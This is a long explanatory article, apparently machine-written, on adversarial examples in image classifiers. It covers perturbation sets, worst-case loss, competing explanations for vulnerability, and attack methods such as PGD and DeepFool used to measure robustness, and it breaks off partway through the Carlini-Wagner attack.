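# Adversarial examples and adversarial search as an approximation to the worst case in neural networks

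## What an adversarial example is, and what "worst case" means here

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning system get it wrong. In the standard case, someone changes each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, choosing the changes so that an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Researchers search for such inputs and use the ones they find to train and test neural networks, treating them as an approximation to the worst input an attacker could supply. Much of the field's work concerns how good that approximation is.

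### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores through many layers of simple arithmetic, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. For example, if a network gives a photograph of a cat the scores 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "deer", the margin is 2. When the margin is negative, the prediction is wrong.

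Training needs a measure of error that varies more smoothly than right or wrong, called the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For the cat above, that probability is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If a small change to the photograph moves the scores to 2.5, 3 and 1, the margin falls to −0.5, the prediction becomes "dog" and the loss rises to 1.05.

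A gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each of a set of numbers increases. Training holds the image fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the weights, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, and each entry's sign shows whether to increase or decrease that value to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so anyone who has the tools to train a network can also use them to attack it.

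Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet holds photographs at ordinary resolution, and its usual benchmark version has more than a million training images in 1,000 categories.

### From spam filters to neural networks

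The first targets were spam filters. Statistical filters of the early 2000s added up evidence from the words in a message, so spammers padded their messages with innocent words. At the MIT Spam Conference in 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed how much the choice of words matters. Wittel and Wu report in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* that random dictionary words had failed, but that he found words that would get a spam message through by working against the configuration of one particular filter. Wittel and Wu then tried an attack that took less effort. They made a thousand versions of a short spam message, each with 100 words appended, and ran them through the SpamBayes filter. With random dictionary words, none of the thousand passed as legitimate mail, but with words from a list of common English words, 943 did. A second filter, CRM114, let nothing through in either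 case.

In the same year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled the contest as a formal game between a classifier and an adversary who incurs a penalty for each change. They studied a naive Bayes filter, which sums a separate contribution from every word, so an adversary who knows the contributions can compute which words to add for the lowest total penalty. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 unaltered messages, and all 481 once the adversary could add up to 20 words to each. A second filter, designed on the assumption that spam had already been altered this way, missed 93 under the same attack. This improvement depends on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's parameters and that the adversary believes it still faces the original filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that perfect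 knowledge of the classifier was unrealistic, and studied an attacker who must first learn about it.

An optimal attack is easy to find when a classifier sums over words, but harder when its boundary is curved. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to attack classifiers with curved boundaries in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, but dating from 2013). They followed the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input, and whenever a step went too far from the original, they moved the point back to the permitted distance. In a toy demonstration, this made a classifier label a handwritten 3 as a 7. The serious test was detecting malicious PDF files from keyword counts, where an attacker can easily add keywords but can't easily remove them without corrupting the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Attackers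 who could not see the detector and trained a substitute on 100 files did only slightly worse.

Neural networks seemed much harder to evade in the same experiment because the search got stuck, a problem that recurs throughout this subject. Their score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps without making progress. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards known legitimate files, it evaded the networks far more often, which showed that the first search had missed harmful inputs that already existed.

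The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network output a chosen wrong class. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine, L-BFGS. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see but made the network misclassify the image. They altered a randomly chosen set of correctly labelled pictures so that AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, labelled them "ostrich". This was surprising because the networks were otherwise accurate. Two of the MNIST networks, for example, misclassified only about 1.6% of test digits.

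### What the attacker may change

We need to define "slightly" before we can measure anything. The perturbation set contains the changes, or perturbations, that the attacker may make to an input. An attack is any procedure that searches this set for a harmful perturbation. In the strict sense, an adversarial example is an input altered by a perturbation from this set that makes the model's prediction wrong.

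Researchers usually describe the set by a single number, ε (epsilon), and a rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") limit, no input value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. The ℓ∞ limit is more common for images, and for small colour images its ε is usually 8/255.

The fraction 8/255 comes from the way computers store colour. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An ε of 8/255 therefore lets each value move by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. This is a small change to one pixel, but the attacker can change all of them at once and choose each value's direction separately. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values.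 Even if every value moves by exactly 8 steps, up or down, there are 2 to the power 3,072 combinations, a number with 925 digits, which is far too many to check one by one.

The two limits allow different perturbations, so a network that withstands one kind may not withstand the other. The ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows all 3,072 values to move by 8/255, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 would forbid that perturbation but allow a single value to move by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

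Both limits stand in for a requirement that is harder to write down, that the change should leave the picture's true content alone. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) choose the set of allowed changes with perceptual similarity in mind and leave better notions of similarity to future work. The natural set is very different for PDF files, where Biggio and colleagues allowed only additions, up to a maximum number.

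The attacker's knowledge is specified separately from the perturbation set. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker lacks both and must use the network's outputs or a substitute network. Substitutes work because adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST, made adversarial examples for the first, and enlarged the perturbations somewhat. The second network misclassified 43% of the resulting images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size.

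### The worst-case loss

Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and $S$ for the perturbation set. The worst-case loss at that input is

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

the highest loss that any allowed perturbation $\delta$ can cause. Finding the perturbation that attains it is the inner maximisation. Ordinary training tries to make the average loss small, where the average runs over inputs and labels from the data:

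$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Mądry and colleagues put the maximum inside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

This second quantity is still an average over images, with the worst case taken only over the perturbations of each image. Adversarial training is meant to make this average small by training the network on perturbed inputs that an attack finds during training.

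Random noise greatly underestimates the maximum. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations found by search, about a sixteenth of that size, reduced accuracy to zero. Harmful directions are rare, so an average over perturbations mostly misses them.

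If the worst-case cross-entropy loss is below about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the correct class has a probability above one half everywhere in the set, so no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. This guarantee requires the true maximum of the loss. An attack such as projected gradient descent, the standard method, computes the loss only at the points it visits, and the loss may be higher elsewhere in the set.

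### Two bounds on robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that checking every perturbation in an ℓ∞ set is computationally intractable in general, and that an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

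A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on a particular image, because it produces an altered version that anyone can run through the network to confirm the wrong answer. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, because the search may have stopped too early, started in the wrong place or run into a flat region, as Biggio's did. Doldo and colleagues report that three steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 4/255 are typically enough to fool an undefended ImageNet network, but that some images need thousands of steps. An evaluation that stopped at a hundred steps would have counted those images as robust.

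Showing that an input has no adversarial example requires a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction for that input. A failed proof, like a failed attack, leaves open whether an adversarial example exists. Szegedy and colleagues already had the idea of a certificate in 2013, when they bounded how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a difference between two inputs. They pointed out that small bounds would guarantee that there are no adversarial examples, but large bounds would not show that any exist. Their bounds were large, and the figures for the eight layers multiply to roughly 790,000.

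Suppose an attack breaks the network's predictions on 30 of 100 test images. These include any images the network already got wrong, since changing nothing is an allowed perturbation. A proof method certifies 50 others, and for the remaining 20 the attack found nothing and the proof failed. Robust accuracy on these images is then at least 50%, the certified share, and at most 70%, the share the attack did not break. Someone who reports only the attack result would report 70% robust accuracy, although the true figure could be as low as 50%. Without the certificates, it could be as low as zero.

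A stronger attack or a sharper proof can narrow the gap. Breaking 5 of the undecided images lowers the upper bound to 65%, and certifying 5 of the others raises the lower bound to 55%. No image can be both broken and certified, provided the attack and the proof use the same network and the same perturbation set.

### Why this worst case is local

The maximum in the worst-case loss is taken over small changes to one known input, not over all possible inputs. A maximum over all inputs would not be useful, because most arrays of pixel values are static and have no correct label. Also, if a network gives different answers for a cat and a dog, its answer has to change somewhere between the two pictures, and next to that point a tiny perturbation flips the prediction. A network whose answer never changed under any small perturbation of any input would have to give every input the same answer. The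 sensible requirement is that the answer changes only well away from real images, and the test images stand in for real images in general.

Robust accuracy measures performance only within the chosen neighbourhoods. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a guarantee against perturbations depends on a stated threat model, which natural changes in the data need not fit. A network could have a proved robust accuracy of 100% at 8/255 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and still mislabel one of the cats when the photograph is turned upside down, because the inverted picture falls outside the neighbourhood of every original.

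## Why small changes to the input change the prediction

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried, but researchers still disagree about why such small changes can alter the prediction. Proposed causes include the way networks add up their inputs, the training data, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and the way networks store information. These explanations overlap, and more than one may be right.

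### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. This contradicted an early guess that deep networks are so strongly curved that wrong answers lie in tiny pockets scattered among the right ones.

A linear score multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by such a score, with positive meaning "cat". Its images have 3,072 values, and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who may change each value by 8/255 lowers the values with positive weights and raises the others, so that every change pushes the score down. The total fall is

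$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \frac{8}{255}\times 3072\times 0.01\approx 0.96.$$

If the attacker instead chooses the direction of each change at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by $\varepsilon\times 0.01\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.017$, about 55 times less than with the chosen perturbation. In practice, random noise of this size will never change the prediction for a cat image with a score of 0.5, yet the chosen perturbation changes it to dog. The factor of 55 is the square root of the number of inputs, so the gap widens as images get larger.

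Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a model does not have to be deep to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% wrong when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range. For deep networks, they used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step as if the network were linear near the image. With the same limit on pixel changes, it made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images. As they moved an image further in the attack direction, the class scores changed almost linearly and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range, which suggests that adversarial examples are not confined to tiny pockets. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a linear classifier both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

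There is good evidence against the strict version of the linear explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the network bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That seems too strong, because a function can bend many times and still keep rising, which is roughly what the score curves show. But as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), a single step would be the best possible attack if the score were truly linear, and attacks with many small steps do better on real networks. The linear explanation also leaves open why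 training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see.

### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that the patterns are real evidence about the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of each image:

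$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training still leads a network to use it because it improves predictions on unaltered images. A network that ignores it has less evidence to use, which is one reason making a network robust can reduce its accuracy.

To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They slightly perturbed each training image until an ordinary network classified it as a chosen target class, and gave it that class as its label. For example, a picture of a cat might be labelled "ship" although it still looked like a cat. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

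The new network learned something useful from the perturbations, which suggests that they are not meaningless quirks of the first network. With randomly chosen targets, it reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

Gabriel Goh replied that some robust evidence might leak into this training set, because pushing a picture towards "ship" could also make it look slightly more like a ship. Ilyas and colleagues report his finding that such leakage yields a small amount of test accuracy. A second version of the experiment largely meets this objection by using a fixed rule to assign the targets, so that every cat, for example, becomes a "ship". A network that relied on visible cat features would then learn to call real cats ships and do badly on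 the test. A network trained on this second set still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

Preetum Nakkiran's reply also limits the claim. He constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. Some adversarial examples therefore do not use predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that fragile features are enough to cause vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the examples that do not use predictive features "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

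Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the network trained on them had almost no robust accuracy.

### Does high dimension make them unavoidable?

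Other researchers have tried to prove that adversarial examples must exist whatever the network has learned. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a classifier must tell points on one sphere from points on a larger sphere with the same centre. They proved that any classifier that misclassifies a small constant fraction of the points is vulnerable to perturbations of size proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions.

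Small changes to the input change the prediction because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a random point is typically about 0.018 above or below the equator. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere. These errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a cap around the pole, but a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches down to a height of about 0.042. Even then, a typical point is only about 0.04 away from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

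This argument depends on the 1%. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method that classifies the same two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack. So a classifier for this task does not have to be vulnerable, although the paper notes that it is hard to train standard networks to be robust on it.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for errors. They treat images as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, and assume that the classifier gives the class in question less than half of the cube. In the form stated by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, who correct a misprint, a random member of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least

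$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest value of the class's probability density. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, $U$ is 1, and ε = 1 already gives 99.3%. That is a short distance, since two random points in a cube with 3,072 dimensions are about 22.6 apart.

Natural images don't satisfy the assumption about $U$. At ε = 1 the bound is above zero only if $U$ is below about 145, so the class would have to fill at least 1/145 of the cube. Nearly all images in the cube look like static, and photographs of cats fill far less than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the share by fitting a box around the images of each class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, a typical box filled about $10^{-1067}$ of the cube. The estimate is rough, because they had to expand a few hundred photographs per class into at least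 30,000 by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering them, but the bound would be above zero only if the estimate were too low by more than a thousand orders of magnitude. For the ℓ∞ limit, Shafahi and colleagues note that their bound on the cube becomes uninformative in high dimension.

Dimension may still matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to several resolutions, trained separate networks at each and measured the smallest perturbation that fooled 90% of the correctly classified images. For their adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the typical change per value on the seed photographs fell from about 4/255 at 64 by 64 pixels to under 2/255 at 400 by 400. But the larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose from about 1.7 to 4.6. Whether the larger images are easier to fool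 therefore depends on the measure. The researchers did not determine whether the trend comes from geometry and the data or from the design of the networks.

Other geometric accounts start from the fact that the data occupy only a small part of the input space. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that images lie near a low-dimensional surface, which leaves many directions off the surface where a network can go wrong. Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of the regions that networks confidently assign to each class. They started from random static, followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident of a chosen class, and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary network, the estimate was about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs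 of a class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, down to about 250 dimensions, and the search had to move further from the static to reach them.

This fits the idea that a cat photograph is fragile because the "dog" region lies close to every image. But the two measurements are not independent, because the samples start as random noise, which varies in every direction, and keep most of that variation when the search needs to change them only slightly. The correlation also doesn't establish whether smaller regions cause robustness or adversarial training produces both.

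### Features that share neurons

A more recent account looks inside the network. Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. The network represents each feature as a direction in the space of the layer's activations, and when there are too many features for all the directions to be at right angles, some overlap. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j),$$

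where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, taken to have length 1. The sum is interference. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many slightly. If 100 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading. This is the arithmetic of the linear account again, applied to features instead of pixels.

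Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether adversarial vulnerability comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has hidden units. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were active less often, the networks represented more of them, and vulnerability generally rose with the number represented. Adversarial training reduced that number. They could not control superposition directly in ResNet-18, a full-size ImageNet classifier, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features. The autoencoder reconstructed activations more accurately when the classifier had been adversarially trained, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

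That last step is weak, because an adversarially trained network that had simply dropped its fragile features would also be easier to reconstruct, as Ilyas and colleagues' account would predict. Sparse autoencoders are also an uncertain instrument. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

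Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made more precise predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They used an artificial task where they could compute the true class after any change. They derived the best perturbation from the overlaps between features and compared it with the one an attack found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5% when the arrangements were free to differ. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

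Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer before the final class scores. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", and overlaps between classes in the narrow layer predicted these side effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded on the wider networks, so interference between classes in that layer can't be the main reason those attacks worked. They therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

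### Which observations separate the accounts

Transfer between networks does little to show which explanation is right, because similar weights, similar fragile features and similar overlaps between features would all produce it. The relabelling experiment rules out the idea that all perturbations are accidents of one network, but it is also less decisive than it first appears. A perturbation that follows a linear classifier's weights also encodes those weights in the new training set, and Gorton and Lewis argue that perturbations made of interfering features would carry useful information in the same way.

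Ilyas and colleagues give stronger evidence that the data matter. They rebuilt the training images, kept the number of dimensions and the ordinary training method the same, and got a more robust network. So neither high dimension nor the linearity of the network's parts can determine a network's robustness regardless of the data. But adversarial examples don't require learned features. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that they also exist for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data.

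## How attacks search for a perturbation

An attacker has to find a harmful perturbation in a set far too large to check exhaustively. Most attacks do this by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They differ in how many steps they take, what they maximise and how much of the network the attacker can see.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to test their linear explanation, moves every input value once, by the full amount that the ℓ∞ limit allows:

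$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The sign function replaces each entry $g_i$ of the gradient with +1 or −1, or with 0 if the entry is zero. A small perturbation $\delta$ of $x$ changes the loss by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, so the sign of $g_i$ alone determines whether to increase or decrease the corresponding input value, as with the weights of a linear classifier. The method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, but only approximate for a deep network.

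The ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so a value with a tiny gradient entry moves as far as one with a large entry. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the total length of the perturbation, so the best linear step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant that uses the gradient vector in place of its sign.

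### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It starts from a random point $x^0$ in the allowed set around the image and repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the projection clips each value to within ε of its original and to the valid range from 0 to 1. Under an ℓ2 limit, it shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. The word "descent" comes from ordinary optimisation, which usually lowers the loss, whereas this search raises it.

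Consider an attack on an image with only two pixels, at 0.50 and 0.20, with ε = 0.10 and a step size of 0.04. For simplicity, the attack starts at the image itself. In this example, the loss rises when the first pixel gets brighter and the second gets darker.

| | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed range | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Start | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| After step 1 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
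| After step 2 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Step 3, before projection | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Step 3, after projection | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The third step carries both pixels past the limit, and the projection moves them back to 0.60 and 0.10. The fast gradient sign method would have reached the same point in one step because the signs of the gradient never changed, but in a real network they often do. Suppose the gradient for the second pixel became positive after step 1. PGD would then raise that pixel from 0.16 to 0.20, then 0.24 and so on, while the one-step method would already have set it to 0.10.

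The loss usually has many local maxima, and the starting point determines which one a run climbs towards. Attackers therefore restart the search from other random points and count an image as broken if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The maxima they reached were about as far apart as random points in the set, but had similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does, but accepted that there might be isolated higher maxima that such searches rarely reach.

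### What makes one attack stronger than another

Two people can run PGD on the same network and report very different robust accuracies, because the method leaves several choices open. The choice of loss often matters most. If $z_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the network is nearly certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and the whole gradient almost vanishes. Large scores alone can cause this. Multiplying the cat's scores of 4, 2 and 1 by 100 leaves the prediction unchanged but lowers the probability of "dog" to about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and the attack leaves every pixel unchanged.

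Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. PGD was ineffective because almost every entry of the gradient was zero, but dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work much better.

An attacker can avoid the problem by maximising the negative of the margin, $\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$. Croce and Hein also proposed a version that does not depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio ("logits" are the raw scores):

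$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat it is −2/3, with or without the factor of 100.

Large steps cross the set quickly but can jump over a maximum. In the two-pixel example, suppose the loss is highest when the second pixel is at 0.11. A step from 0.10 raises the pixel to 0.14, where the gradient has the opposite sign, so the next step lowers it back to 0.10. The search then alternates between these two points however many steps it takes.

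Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the search. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points, which for a budget of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since the previous check and the step size was not halved at that check. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. It also uses momentum, which means that each new step keeps part of the previous movement.

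Croce and Hein compared these choices on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They measured the average robust accuracy under each attack, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. Among the versions of ordinary PGD, the one with momentum and steps of ε/4 most often did best. With cross-entropy, it left an accuracy of 54.84%. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered this to 50.42%, while switching to Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered it only to 54.00%. Auto-PGD with the scale-free loss lowered it to 48.53%.

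Doldo and colleagues kept the fixed step size and stopped the search once it entered a cycle. With a fixed step and no momentum, a search that returns to an earlier point must repeat the same path, so stopping there doesn't change the result. On a large ImageNet network, this cut the number of steps for the whole test set from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. Across twelve networks, the reduction ranged from under 2% to 96%. An attacker can use the freed steps for new random starts, although in their tests this lowered robust accuracy by less than half a point.

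They also report that fixed-step PGD often beats Auto-PGD, but at least one of the larger gaps they report is doubtful. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with extra unlabelled images, their run of Auto-PGD left 69.35% robust accuracy, compared with 62.02% for PGD. Croce and Hein's own run of Auto-PGD left only 61.74% on what appears to be the same network, since both papers give its clean accuracy as 89.69%. A fault in the later run seems a more likely explanation for the gap than a real weakness that large in Auto-PGD.

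The attacker must also choose a goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack tries to produce one chosen class. Running a targeted attack once for each of several wrong classes often fools the model on more images than an untargeted attack does, even though each run has a stricter goal. This is because an untargeted margin attack pushes the input toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and another class may be easier to reach.

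In Croce and Hein's comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, targeting lowered the measured robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases when they used the scale-free loss. The largest drop was from 48.41% to 35.93%. The comparison slightly favours targeting, because the targeted attack tried nine target classes while the untargeted attack had five random starts. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better.

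### Searching for the smallest harmful change

PGD asks how high the loss can go within a fixed limit. Other attacks look for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{such that the network misclassifies } x+\delta.$$

This gives a distance for each image, and the distances together give robust accuracy at every ε. If the distances for four images are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, measured robust accuracy is 75% at ε = 0.5 and 25% at ε = 1. These figures are still upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. The shortest perturbation ends just past the boundary between two classes, where the network scores them almost equally, whereas a search for the highest loss continues towards a confident wrong answer and usually ends with a perturbation of the full size ε.

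Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a case they could solve exactly. If a linear classifier gives an image the score $f(x)$ and predicts the class from its sign, the shortest ℓ2 path to the boundary runs straight along the weights $w$:

$$\delta=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

For the linear cat-and-dog classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, a cat image with a score of 0.5 is 0.90 from the boundary. Changing each pixel value by only about 4/255 is enough to reach it.

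For a network, DeepFool pretends that all the scores are linear around the current image. It estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class $k$ by dividing the gap in scores by the length of the difference between the two gradients:

$$\frac{|z_k-z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\|_2}.$$

DeepFool moves to the nearest estimated decision boundary, recomputes the scores and gradients, and repeats until the prediction changes. Because the search tends to stop on the boundary itself, it finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say the method does not guarantee the smallest possible perturbation, since each move takes only the best local option.

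On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations had an average length of 2.3% of the image's own ℓ2 length, and each took 1.1 seconds to compute. The method of Szegedy and colleagues averaged 2.4% but took more than 50 seconds. The fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds and averaged 12%. Comparing ℓ2 lengths is unfair to this method because it works under an ℓ∞ limit, and here it used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets no ε, however large, fooled the network on every image.

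Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, spent far more computation per image. For a target class $t$, their ℓ2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i-z_t,\ -\kappa\Big),$$

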